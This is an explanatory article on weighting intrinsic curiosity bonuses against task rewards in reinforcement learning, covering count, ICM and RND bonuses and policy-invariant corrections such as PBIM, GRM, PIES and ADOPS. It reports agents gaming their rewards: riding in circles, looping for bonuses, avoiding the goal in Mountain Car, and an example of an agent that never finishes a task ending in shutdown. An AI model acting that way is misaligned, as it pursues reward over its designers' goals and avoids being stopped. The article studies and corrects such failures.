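# Mixing intrinsic and extrinsic rewards: how the weight is chosen and what it does to an agent's goals

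## What are extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, and how are they added together?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In a video game, the reward is typically a gain in score. Some tasks give reward so rarely that an agent acting at random almost never receives any, so it has nothing to learn from. Researchers often address this by adding a second reward, which the learning system computes from the agent's experience and which is largest when the agent meets something new or surprising. They call the task's reward extrinsic and the added one intrinsic. They multiply the intrinsic reward by a number, called the weight, and add the result to the extrinsic reward. The agent learns from this sum, but its designers judge it only on the extrinsic reward.

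### The basic terms

At each time step the environment is in some state. The agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions of what follows from this. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for each state it supplies either one action or a probability for every available action. The return is the total of the rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

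G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and at γ = 0.999, it counts for about 90%. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

Most algorithms also learn a value function V(s), which estimates the expected return from state s under the current policy. Its main use is to judge whether an action led to a better or worse return than expected. Suppose V predicts a return of 5 from some state, and the agent takes an action there and then collects 7. The difference, 2, is the advantage of that action, and the algorithm makes the action more probable in that state. A negative advantage makes it less probable.

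### Why rare rewards defeat random exploration

If every reward so far has been zero, the value function settles at zero everywhere, every advantage is zero, and the algorithm has no signal to favor one action over another. The agent first has to come across a reward. The simplest way to look for one is to act at random some of the time. Amin and colleagues, following a distinction that Sebastian Thrun drew in 1992, call this undirected exploration. Directed exploration uses what the agent has seen to steer it towards states it has seldom visited.

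Undirected exploration works well when rewards are dense, but it can fail completely when they are sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Never Give Up* that random methods eventually find the optimal policy in small problems, but that the number of steps they need grows exponentially with the number of states. For example, if a reward lies at the end of one exact sequence of 20 actions, with four actions available at each step, an agent acting at random finds it about once in a trillion attempts. The odds are better in real games, where many sequences lead to the same place, but they can still be too low for random exploration to succeed.

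The standard example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari 2600 game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. A random agent picks up the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps, and gets out of that room once every few million, according to the same paper. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) found that most published agents scored close to zero on the game and never saw most of the level.

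Burda and colleagues note that random play does eventually reach the key, and that by 2018 well-built agents with no special exploration method reliably scored about 2,500 points, still well below the average human score of 4,753. The early scores of zero were therefore partly failures of learning, not only of exploration. On *Pitfall!*, another Atari game with very sparse rewards, their agents found no positive reward, with or without an intrinsic reward.

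### Two kinds of reward

The extrinsic reward defines the task. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) tested an agent's navigation in the game Doom. The agent received +1 for finding a vest somewhere in nine connected rooms and zero for everything else. The best route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps. The learning system itself generates the intrinsic reward, or bonus, without reference to the vest.

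Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed the word "intrinsic" from psychology, where it describes behaviour that someone engages in "for its own sake" and not as a step towards solving a practical problem. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, called the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation, in computational terms, "murky and controversial". Both rewards are numbers to the learning algorithm, and they differ in how the designer uses them. Amin and colleagues reserve "intrinsically motivated" for methods that explore without any extrinsic reward, and call methods that add the two rewards "bonus-based". Most of the papers discussed here use "intrinsic reward" and "bonus" interchangeably.

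### Where the idea came from

Adding the two rewards is an old idea. Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, paired a controller with a world model, a module that learns to predict the next observation, and rewarded the controller whenever the model predicted wrongly. As the model improves, the errors and the reward shrink, and the controller moves on to something else, which is the "boredom" of the title.

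Schmidhuber pointed out a flaw in his own scheme the same year, in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991). Where the environment is partly random, the errors never shrink and the controller keeps collecting reward for watching noise. He therefore rewarded changes in the reliability of the predictions instead of the errors. His algorithm adds this quantity to the external reward with no weight. In an artificial world of 100 states, the world model's error fell up to ten times faster than under random search. That experiment measured how well the system learned to predict its world, so it gives little evidence about whether the added reward helps with a task.

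Schmidhuber later generalized the sum in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010), where the total reward is any function g of the external and intrinsic rewards, such as g(a, b) = a + b. The intrinsic reward there is the improvement in the agent's model of the world. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) makes the same split and expressly sets aside "the possibility that curiosity can be harmful". Chentanez and colleagues instead wanted agents to build a hierarchy of reusable skills that might serve many later problems.

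Bellemare and colleagues then connected this line of work with a separate, more statistical one that rewards an agent for visiting states it has rarely seen. They linked the two through information gain, which measures how much a model changes after one more observation. They proved that, for a certain class of models, information gain is at most one divided by a generalised visit count. They also showed that the approach could make progress on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and a series of new bonuses followed.

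### Four common bonuses

**Visit counts.** With n(s) for the number of times the agent has been in state s, the bonus is

r_int = 1/√n(s)

Intuitively, the agent learns less from each visit than from the one before. The bonus uses a square root because statistical uncertainty shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of visits. Bellemare and colleagues cite a result by Kolter and Ng (2009) that an agent whose bonuses shrink as fast as 1/n explores too little to guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

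Plain counting breaks down on video images, since an agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They took a model that assigns a probability to each screen and compared that probability before (ρ) and after (ρ′) the model had seen the screen once more:

N̂ = ρ·(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a screen once more barely changes the probability the model assigns to it, the model has already been trained on many similar screens, and the pseudo-count N̂ is high. Their bonus, including the weight, was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a wholly new screen and about 0.005 at a pseudo-count of 100. Within 50 million frames of play, their agent was getting through 15 of the 24 rooms, and one run scored 6,600 points.

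**Prediction error.** The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) of Pathak and colleagues predicts the features φ of the next state from the current state and action, and pays the agent for the error:

r_int = ½·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ̂(s′) is the prediction and φ(s′) what the agent then observes. What the system cannot yet predict, it has probably not yet explored. The choice of features matters, because predicting raw pixels would reward an agent for ever for looking at leaves in the wind. So Pathak and colleagues trained the features on a different job, guessing which action led from one state to the next. Leaves are no help with that, and the features have no reason to represent them. (This does not remove every distraction by noise.)

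**Random network distillation (RND).** Burda and colleagues took a neural network f with random weights, froze it, and trained a second network f̂ to reproduce its output on whatever the agent sees:

r_int = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

A network's error is usually low on inputs like those it has trained on, so a large error marks an unfamiliar state. The frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, so randomness in what happens next cannot by itself keep the error high. Burda and colleagues tested the link between error and unfamiliarity on images of handwritten digits. The more examples of a digit the second network had trained on, the smaller its error was on new examples of that digit.

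**Novelty within an episode.** An episode is one play of the game from start to finish. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues keep a memory of the states visited in the current episode, and empty it when the next one begins:

r_int = 1/√n_ep(s)

Returning to a room in the same episode gives little bonus, but the room gives a bonus again in the next episode, so the agent keeps revisiting areas it may not have fully explored. In practice, n_ep is a sum of similarities between the current state and its nearest neighbours in the memory. The full Never Give Up agent multiplies the episodic bonus by a factor between 1 and 5 from RND, which slowly reduces the bonus for states familiar from earlier episodes. It was the first agent to score on *Pitfall!* without human demonstrations or hand-crafted features, with a mean score of 8,400 points.

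The first three bonuses are meant to shrink towards zero as states become familiar, so that the extrinsic reward then determines what the agent learns. The episodic bonus does not vanish, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that it will always partly drive a policy trained on it.

### The weighted sum

With β for the weight, the reward the agent trains on at each step is

r = r_ext + β·r_int

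and the quantity its policy maximises, the mixed objective, is the expected discounted total of that sum:

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ·(r_ext + β·r_int)] = J_ext(π) + β·J_int(π)

β sets the exchange rate between the two rewards. At β = 0.05, one unit of extrinsic reward counts as much for the agent as 20 units of intrinsic reward received at the same moment. At β = 0, only the extrinsic reward counts. The split on the right assumes a single discount factor. Burda and colleagues used a different one for each reward, which required two separate value functions.

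Some authors write the sum another way. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give it as a weighted average, with λ between 0 and 1:

r = (1 − λ)·r_ext + λ·r_int

For any λ below 1, the factor (1 − λ) comes out in front:

r = (1 − λ)·[r_ext + (λ/(1 − λ))·r_int]

The expression in brackets is the first form with β = λ/(1 − λ). The factor outside the brackets is the same positive number at every step, so it scales every policy's expected return equally, and the two forms rank policies in the same order. An even split, λ = 0.5, corresponds to β = 1, and λ = 0.9 corresponds to β = 9. At λ = 1 the extrinsic reward drops out, which no finite β can reproduce. Training runs with matching weights may still differ, because many algorithms take smaller learning steps when all the rewards are smaller.

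Finding the weight in a paper takes some care. Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022), in *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning*, write the β form explicitly and observe that people often tune β by hand. Other papers put the weight inside the bonus or in an appendix. Pathak and colleagues use β and λ to balance parts of the training loss rather than the two rewards. Burda and colleagues write a plain sum in their main text, but their list of settings gives coefficients of 2 for the extrinsic reward and 1 for the intrinsic reward.

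| Source | The sum as written | Weight β on the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber (1991) | external reward + change in confidence | 1 (no weight) |
| Bellemare and colleagues | bonus added to the game reward | 0.05, inside the bonus |
| Pathak and colleagues | r_int + r_ext | η, inside the bonus |
| Burda and colleagues | r_ext + r_int, with coefficients 2 and 1 | 0.5 |
| Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues | r_ext + β·r_int | several values at once, including 0 |
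| Andres and colleagues | r_ext + β·r_int | fixed or changing during training |
| Yu and colleagues | (1 − λ)·r_ext + λ·r_int | λ/(1 − λ) |

The weights in the last column cannot be compared with one another because they multiply quantities in different units, such as a count bonus (weighted 0.05) and a network's error (weighted 0.5).

### Trained on the sum, judged on the task

According to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, researchers usually train agents on the combined reward but measure their performance on the extrinsic reward only. A high combined reward therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on the task.

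Burda and colleagues tested an intrinsic reward on its own by training agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* with only the RND bonus, then measuring their game scores. The agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and in the best setting four runs out of five reached a top score of 6,700, above the human average. Seeking novelty also brought in points because keys open doors and doors lead to new rooms. But the scores did not stay high, because picking up the same objects eventually became routine and no longer earned a bonus, so the agents had no incentive to continue. When the extrinsic reward is added, a scoring move is still rewarded after its novelty has worn off, and RND agents trained with both rewards finished with a mean score of 8,152.

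## When does the bonus change which behaviour is best, and can that be avoided?

A bonus changes which policy is best whenever some other policy gains more from the bonus than it loses on the task. If π* is a best policy for the extrinsic reward and π is a rival, the rival comes out ahead on the mixed objective when

β·[J_int(π) − J_int(π*)] > J_ext(π*) − J_ext(π)

Even a very small weight on the bonus can change which behaviour is best, because an agent may be able to collect the bonus on every step but the task's reward only once.

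### A loop against a goal

Suppose a goal pays an extrinsic reward R and ends the episode. Elsewhere, the agent can walk round a loop that pays a bonus b at every step for ever. If the agent takes k steps and reaches the goal on the next one, it earns γᵏ·R. If it stays in the loop, it earns

β·b + γ·β·b + γ²·β·b + … = β·b/(1 − γ)

The goal is most attractive when it is one action away (k = 0) and worth the full R. Even then, looping is better if

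β·b > (1 − γ)·R

If an agent can collect a weighted bonus of more than (1 − γ)R per step forever, the bonus is worth more than a goal with reward R at any distance, because discounting makes more distant goals worth less. This threshold is 1% of R per step at γ = 0.99 and 0.1% at γ = 0.999. For a goal 100 steps away, with no bonus on the route, 0.37% of R per step is enough at γ = 0.99. Researchers choose high discount factors so that distant rewards still count, but this also makes an endless bonus worth more.

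Looping for a while and then going to the goal is never better than both looping forever and leaving at once, because its value is a weighted average of theirs. If the episode has a time limit, though, the best plan above the threshold is to loop until just enough steps remain to reach the goal, and then go there.

The blog post *Goal Hijacking* makes the same comparison and points out that the intrinsic return cannot exceed β/(1 − γ) times the largest possible bonus. In principle, a designer could therefore make R large enough to outweigh it. In one of the post's examples, an agent gets a small reward for every step it stays active, but its task ends in a shutdown state. If the small reward is above the threshold, the agent gets a higher total return by never finishing the task.

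*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) notes that lowering the weight until the unwanted behaviour stops may also make the bonus less useful for exploration, and does not generally guarantee that the best policies stay the same.

### A bonus that fades

Most novelty bonuses shrink with familiarity, which helps, but less than one might expect. Take the count bonus β/√n, and suppose that the goal is one action away. The agent can also stay where it is and collect the bonus for its n-th visit. If it waits one step, it gets β/√n now and the goal's reward one step later, when R is worth γ·R. Waiting is better as long as

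β/√n > (1 − γ)·R

so the agent leaves after about

n = (β/((1 − γ)·R))²

visits. The bonus only falls from there, so if one more step of waiting does not pay, a longer wait does not pay either. With R = 1, the numbers are:

| Weight β | Visits before leaving, γ = 0.99 | Visits before leaving, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The waiting time grows with the square of the weight, so a weight ten times larger keeps the agent waiting a hundred times longer in a single state. An agent that can move among 100 equally novel states at β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 can spend about 10,000 steps on them before the goal becomes the better choice.

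The agent does leave eventually, so a bonus based on lifetime counts doesn't change the best policy in the long run, but training may end before then. *Goal Hijacking* recommends bonuses that decay with the visit count, on the grounds that their sum is then finite. But the sum of 1/√n grows without limit. It is roughly 2√n over the first n visits, or about 19 after 100 visits and 199 after 10,000. The sum of 1/n also grows without limit, though very slowly. A bonus with a finite total therefore has to shrink faster than 1/n, but by Kolter and Ng's result, even 1/n shrinks too fast to guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

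If the visit counts reset each episode, the bonus returns to full size. Forbes and colleagues tested such a bonus, β/n, in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. Episodes last at most 640 steps. With β = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the first visit to a square earns a bonus of 0.005, while each step of delay reduces the discounted value of the goal by up to 0.01, so the agent gains nothing by dawdling. After training, it took 37.3 steps per episode on average, against 35.9 for an agent with no bonus. With β = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, the first visit earns 0.02 and a step of delay loses at most 0.005. The agent then took 60.5 steps, while the best methods in the same test needed about 36. Removing the bonus would not have helped, because the agent without one failed to learn the task at this discount factor.

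### Potential-based shaping

One kind of added reward leaves the best policies unchanged at any weight. It comes from research on reward shaping, where a designer adds rewards to guide an agent towards a goal. In a commonly cited failure, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on each lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several such failures to the form of the added reward and gave a form that avoids them.

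Their method assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state. It might be higher for states closer to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then adds the reward

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem says that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property known as policy invariance. The proof is short. Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted total of the added rewards is

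[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. If Φ is bounded, the last term shrinks to zero, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change the state it started in, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

The same argument works from any later state. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The added reward changes it to

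Q_new(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The correction does not depend on the action, so the best action stays the same. This holds for any weight β, because β·F is the added reward for the potential β·Φ.

For example, let γ = 0.99, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. Moving from A to B gives a bonus of 9.9. Moving back gives a bonus of −10, which one step of discounting reduces to −9.9. The two bonuses sum to zero, so an agent gains nothing by going in circles.

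Episodes that end need one more condition. If the last state is s_N, the sum leaves an extra term, γᴺ·Φ(s_N), which the agent can influence by choosing where and when to finish. The agent could then prefer a bad ending with high potential to a good one with low potential. Forbes and colleagues credit Grześ (2017) with the remedy of setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q-values include the potential. Shaping of this kind therefore amounts to a better or worse first guess at the Q-values. The ideal guess would be the optimal value function, which Ng and colleagues suggested as a potential. The agent would then only have to look one step ahead, but a designer who knew that function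 would hardly need to train the agent.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows a converse, that adding any reward that isn't potential-based may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment. Some of these rewards are still harmless. For example, adding a second copy of the extrinsic reward doesn't change which policy is best, although that copy is not potential-based in general. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that additional structure allows broader classes of useful shaping signals, although people sometimes take the converse to mean that all of them must be potential-based.

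### Why ordinary bonuses do not fit

A count bonus is positive on every visit, so a round trip always adds reward, which no potential over states can produce. The bonus also depends on history. The same move may earn a bonus of 1 the first time and 0.1 the hundredth, and under RND the bonus depends on everything the predictor network has trained on so far. The original theorem covers potentials that depend only on the current state.

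Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended potential-based shaping by allowing the potential to change over time. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) then proposed a way to turn any added reward into a potential-based one, by learning a suitable potential during training. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found a mistake in the proof for this method. The method corrected for the initial potential, but the agent has to correct for the current one to recover the best policy. In a two-by-two grid with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal, the published method never settled on the best route, while the corrected version did.

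Forbes and colleagues found a way round the problem in 2024. Let U_t be the discounted total of the bonuses from step t to the end of the episode, and F_t the bonus at step t. Then by definition

F_t = U_t − γ·U_{t+1}

Any bonus therefore has the required form, with −U_t as the potential, even though nobody knows U_t in advance. But the last part of the proof fails, because U_t remains in the sum and depends on what the agent does next. Their solution is to change how the episode ends.

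### Taking the bonus back: PBIM and GRM

Their first method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), works as follows:

1. During the episode, the agent receives its bonuses as usual.
2. On the last step, the system deducts all of them, scaled up to allow for discounting. A bonus F_i from step i of an episode with N steps becomes a deduction of F_i/γᴺ⁻¹⁻ⁱ.
3. The discounted total of bonuses and deductions is then exactly zero.

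From any point in the episode, the only net effect still to come is the deduction for bonuses the agent has already collected. The agent can no longer change that deduction, so it does not affect which action is best. This requires that each bonus depend only on what the agent has done so far, which is true of counts, ICM and RND but not of empowerment, which depends on what the agent could do later. The method also requires that episodes end, because in the endless loop above the deduction would never come.

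Forbes and colleagues delayed the deduction in the hope that the agent would pursue bonuses early in training and learn only later that they add up to zero. If it learned at once that every bonus would be cancelled, it would have no reason to pursue any of them. The drawback is that the agent may first learn that states near the end of an episode are bad, because the deductions arrive there. In many tasks, those states are the closest to the goal. A normalised version of PBIM reduces this effect by subtracting a running average from each bonus.

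Generalized reward matching (GRM) allows the deductions to come earlier. A matching function specifies when the system takes back each bonus. The system must take back every bonus exactly once in total, and never before the agent has received it. Forbes and colleagues proved that every method of this type is policy-invariant, and that GRM covers all potential-based rewards that satisfy their condition for invariance. In the simplest family, the deduction comes D steps after the bonus, or at the end of the episode if that is sooner. With D = 10 and γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 leads ten steps later to a deduction of about 1.1. A very large D gives PBIM, and D = 0 cancels each bonus immediately.

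In DoorKey, at γ = 0.995, the average number of steps per episode after training was as follows:

| Bonus | β = 0.02 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Plain count bonus | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| PBIM, normalised | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| PBIM, not normalised | 635.9 | 634.7 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 10, not normalised | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 36.3 | 37.5 |
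| GRM, D = 1, not normalised | 634.5 | 35.7 |

Values near 640 mean the agent almost never reached the goal. GRM with D = 10 did well in all four cases and learned faster than the plain bonus. The theorem covers every PBIM and GRM row, yet PBIM without normalisation failed completely at both weights, as did GRM with D = 1 without normalisation at β = 0.02. Normalised PBIM still took about 15 steps more than necessary. For D = 1 without normalisation, Forbes and colleagues explain that neighbouring steps usually have similar bonuses, so each deduction slightly exceeds the bonus that comes with it. The agent then receives small penalties for staying in the areas it should explore.

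Another experiment used Cliff Walking, a task that needs no bonus, in which an agent has to walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal 13 moves away. With no bonus, the agent found the best route in about 500 episodes. With plain RND, weighted at 1,000 and adjusted so that it would not fade, the agent took about 4,000 episodes to reach similar scores and settled on a longer route. With normalised PBIM or GRM, it learned about as fast as with no bonus. A longer version of the cliff was meant to show where bonuses become necessary, but the agent without one again scored about as well as any other, so this experiment provides little evidence about hard exploration.

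### Fading the bonus out: PIES

Behboudian and colleagues took a simpler approach with policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), designed for expert advice in the form of any added reward. The agent learns one value function for the task's reward and another for the advice. To choose an action, it adds the advice value, multiplied by a weight ξ, to the task value. The weight starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on, the agent acts on the task's value function alone, so bad advice can't affect its final policy.

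In the two-by-two grid, PIES found the best route even when advised to move away from the goal, and with good advice it learned slightly faster than with none. It also learned faster with good advice in a larger grid and in cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. However, Behboudian and colleagues tuned the schedule to the quality of the advice. In the small grid, the weight reached zero after 5 episodes for the bad advice and after 50 for the good. In a new task, the quality of the advice may be unknown. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises this objection, noting that a fixed schedule can waste training on bad advice and drop good advice too soon.

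### Correcting the bonus action by action: ADOPS

PBIM and GRM make the bonuses add up to a total that the agent's next action can't change. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is stricter than necessary. A bonus can favour some actions over others, as long as it never makes a worse action look better than a best one. The paper's method, ADOPS, changes the bonus only where it would break this condition.

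The system keeps one value function for the extrinsic reward and another for the bonus. For each action, it computes one advantage for the task (A_ext) and one for the bonus (A_int). It then applies two rules:

- If A_ext is negative, the sum A_ext + A_int must also be negative. If it isn't, the system lowers the bonus until the sum is just below zero.
- If A_ext is zero or positive, the sum must not be negative. If it is, the system raises the bonus until the sum is zero.

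Suppose an action loses 0.3 on the task but gains 0.5 in bonuses. The sum is +0.2, so ADOPS cuts the bonus by slightly more than 0.2. If the action gained only 0.1 in bonuses, the sum would be −0.2, and ADOPS would not change the bonus. In both cases, the action ends up with a negative total, just as it does on the task alone.

Unlike PBIM, ADOPS does not require that episodes end or that the bonus be independent of future actions. It also covers harmless rewards that GRM can't represent, such as giving the extrinsic reward twice. Its proof does assume that the value functions are accurate, and that training never settles on a policy if changing one action in one state would clearly improve it. The second assumption seems reasonable, but the first is a problem early in training, when the value functions are mostly guesses. For example, before the agent has found any reward, A_ext is zero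 for every action, so it gives no basis for deciding which bonuses to cut.

For this reason, Forbes and colleagues also tested ADOPES, a version in which the agent starts with the plain bonus and the correction grows to full strength by the end of training. Unlike PIES, which fades out the bonus itself, ADOPES lets the agent keep it.

### Bonuses as estimates of the value of information

These methods take an existing bonus and limit the damage it can do. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) instead asks what a bonus ought to measure. It considers an ideal learner that doesn't know which environment it is in, but assigns a probability to each possibility and updates these probabilities as it goes. The learner's problem is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the state includes the learner's position and everything it has observed so far.

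In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed where it can eat for a reward of 21. It can also give up 5 reward to visit a neighbouring bush, which has better food in one case out of ten. A short-sighted caterpillar should stay and eat. With a high enough discount factor, the visit is worthwhile, because the caterpillar can stay on the bush if the food is better and return to the weed permanently if it is not. The ideal learner explores only when it expects to gain more reward from the knowledge than it loses by exploring.

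Lidayan and colleagues split the value of being in state s with history h into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the state would be worth to a learner that had observed nothing yet. The value of information is what the history adds:

V_info(s, h) = V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)

Here V* is the expected return of the ideal learner, and h₀ is the empty history at the start. On this account, novelty bonuses stand in for the value of information, which common reinforcement learning algorithms ignore. The bonuses help when novelty rises with the value of information and mislead the agent when it doesn't. For example, a television showing random channels always produces prediction errors, but nothing an agent learns from it leads to more reward.

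The account also suggests a different potential, Φ(h), which depends on the whole history. The bonus is the change in it:

F = γ·Φ(h_t) − Φ(h_{t−1})

Lidayan and colleagues proved that this form never changes which learning algorithm is best, where the best is the one that earns the most on average while it is still learning. This matters mainly for meta-learning, where one system trains another to learn well. They tested the result on a game of 10 pulls on two slot machines, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%. A direct bonus for pulling the first machine that paid out produced learners that stuck with the wrong machine whenever it paid out first. Using the count of those pulls as a potential instead sped up training and still led to the best strategy.

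For the final policy in a single environment, the theorem also requires that the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training. Its total rise is then finite, unlike the total of a 1/√n bonus. For any chosen ε, there is therefore a point after which less than ε remains to be gained from the potential, and from then on the policy that maximises the combined reward is within ε of the best one for the task. One potential that meets both conditions is the number of different states the agent has visited, because each state can raise it only once.

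Lidayan and colleagues tested this with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. An agent whose bonus came from a potential equal to the number of different levers tried so far explored more than an agent with no bonus, and still settled on the right lever. An agent given a bonus for varied behaviour kept going back to other levers even after finding the right one. They also tested Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to reach the top. When the bonus was the car's distance from the bottom, the agent learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the bonus. When the bonus came from a potential equal to the greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over time, the agent reached the goal sooner than it did without a bonus and did not learn to avoid it.

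Prediction errors can rise as well as fall, so ICM does not qualify for this approach until someone redesigns it by hand. Lidayan and colleagues suggest combining an ordinary potential, based on the errors of a fixed model, with another based on the best accuracy the learned model has reached so far. They also criticise PBIM for cancelling all bonuses at the end of each episode, because what an agent has learned is still useful in the next one.

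### The cost of policy invariance

Policy invariance means that the bonus doesn't change which policy is best, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent finds that policy quickly, or at all. For example, GRM with D = 0 cancels every bonus immediately, which satisfies the theorem but doesn't help the agent explore.

Less extreme cases have the same problem. When Behboudian and colleagues gave the corrected version of Harutyunyan's method good advice, the agent learned more slowly than with no advice. In Mountain Car, using the car's current distance from the bottom as an ordinary potential stopped the agent from avoiding the goal but did not help it learn. Forbes and colleagues explain how this can happen with methods that take the bonus back. The agent may learn that the bonuses cancel out before it learns to solve the task, and so stop following them too early.

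The most demanding test so far is on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where Forbes and colleagues (2025) applied each method to an RND agent and compared the results with plain RND.

PBIM never scored a point. Episodes can last 4,500 steps, and at γ = 0.99, a bonus from the first step becomes a deduction about 10¹⁹ times as large on the last. The agent quickly settled on a single action, which was to stand still. GRM worked best with the shortest delay, D = 1, but still scored significantly less than plain RND. (There was only one run for each version of PBIM, but with deductions of this size, more runs would probably not have helped.)

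With PIES, the weight of the bonus fell to zero by halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its scores fell rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. The agent seems to have needed the bonus in this game both to start scoring and to keep scoring. Forbes and colleagues attribute the good start to the lower weight, and ADOPES also learned faster when they halved its initial weight.

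ADOPES, the version that phases the correction in, had the highest scores overall. It was also the only policy-invariant method to beat plain RND by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each), which basic ADOPS did not. The evidence is encouraging but not strong, because it comes from a single game and a comparison of many variants. The proof also assumes accurate value functions, which no agent has in a game this hard. GRM has had some independent use on easier tasks. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) found that it reduced the side effects of bonuses in some grid worlds but not in others.

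## How are two rewards of different size and timing put on one scale?

The weight β is meaningful only if one knows how large the two rewards are, because the bonus's influence depends on how β times the typical bonus compares with the typical extrinsic reward. At β = 0.5, a prediction error of 2 adds as much as a point in the game, and an error of 0.002 adds a thousandth of that. The size of the error can depend on arbitrary choices. In the RND formula, for example, doubling the number of outputs of the random network roughly doubles the bonus, although the game has not changed.

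*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) lists the weights on the intrinsic reward that make it about equal in size to the extrinsic reward for RND agents in six Atari games. These weights include 5 in *Venture* and *Time Pilot*, 23 in *James Bond*, 30 in *Yars' Revenge* and 388 in *Enduro*. With a weight of 30 in every game, the intrinsic reward would be six times as large as the extrinsic reward in *Venture* and about a thirteenth as large in *Enduro*.

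When the extrinsic reward is sparse, an intrinsic bonus given at every step can add up to more than the extrinsic reward, even if each bonus is small. It therefore makes more sense to compare returns than single rewards.

Finally, the bonus changes size during training. If it shrinks to a tenth of its original size as states become familiar, the sum changes as if β had been divided by ten. For this reason, *When Should Agents Explore?* (Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2021) suggests that setting how much of its time an agent spends exploring may be easier than setting a weight on its bonus, especially if the extrinsic reward also varies in size.

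### How RND combines the rewards

Burda and colleagues gave the most widely copied answer. They trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy. In each round, 128 copies of the game run in parallel for 128 steps each. The system then processes these 16,384 steps as follows:

1. It normalises the screens that go into the two RND networks. From each pixel it subtracts a running mean, then divides by a running standard deviation and cuts off the result at −5 and 5. The random network never trains, so it can't adapt to the look of a particular game. Without this step its output might hardly vary between screens, and the bonus would carry little information.
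2. It computes the bonus for each step and divides it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns.
3. It clips the extrinsic reward to between −1 and 1, so that gains of 100 points and 1,000 points both count as 1.
4. It computes one advantage for each reward, A_E and A_I, using separate value functions and discount factors.
5. It adds the advantages with the coefficients from the paper's appendix, A = 2·A_E + 1·A_I, and updates the policy on the result.
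6. It trains the predictor network on a random quarter of the steps.

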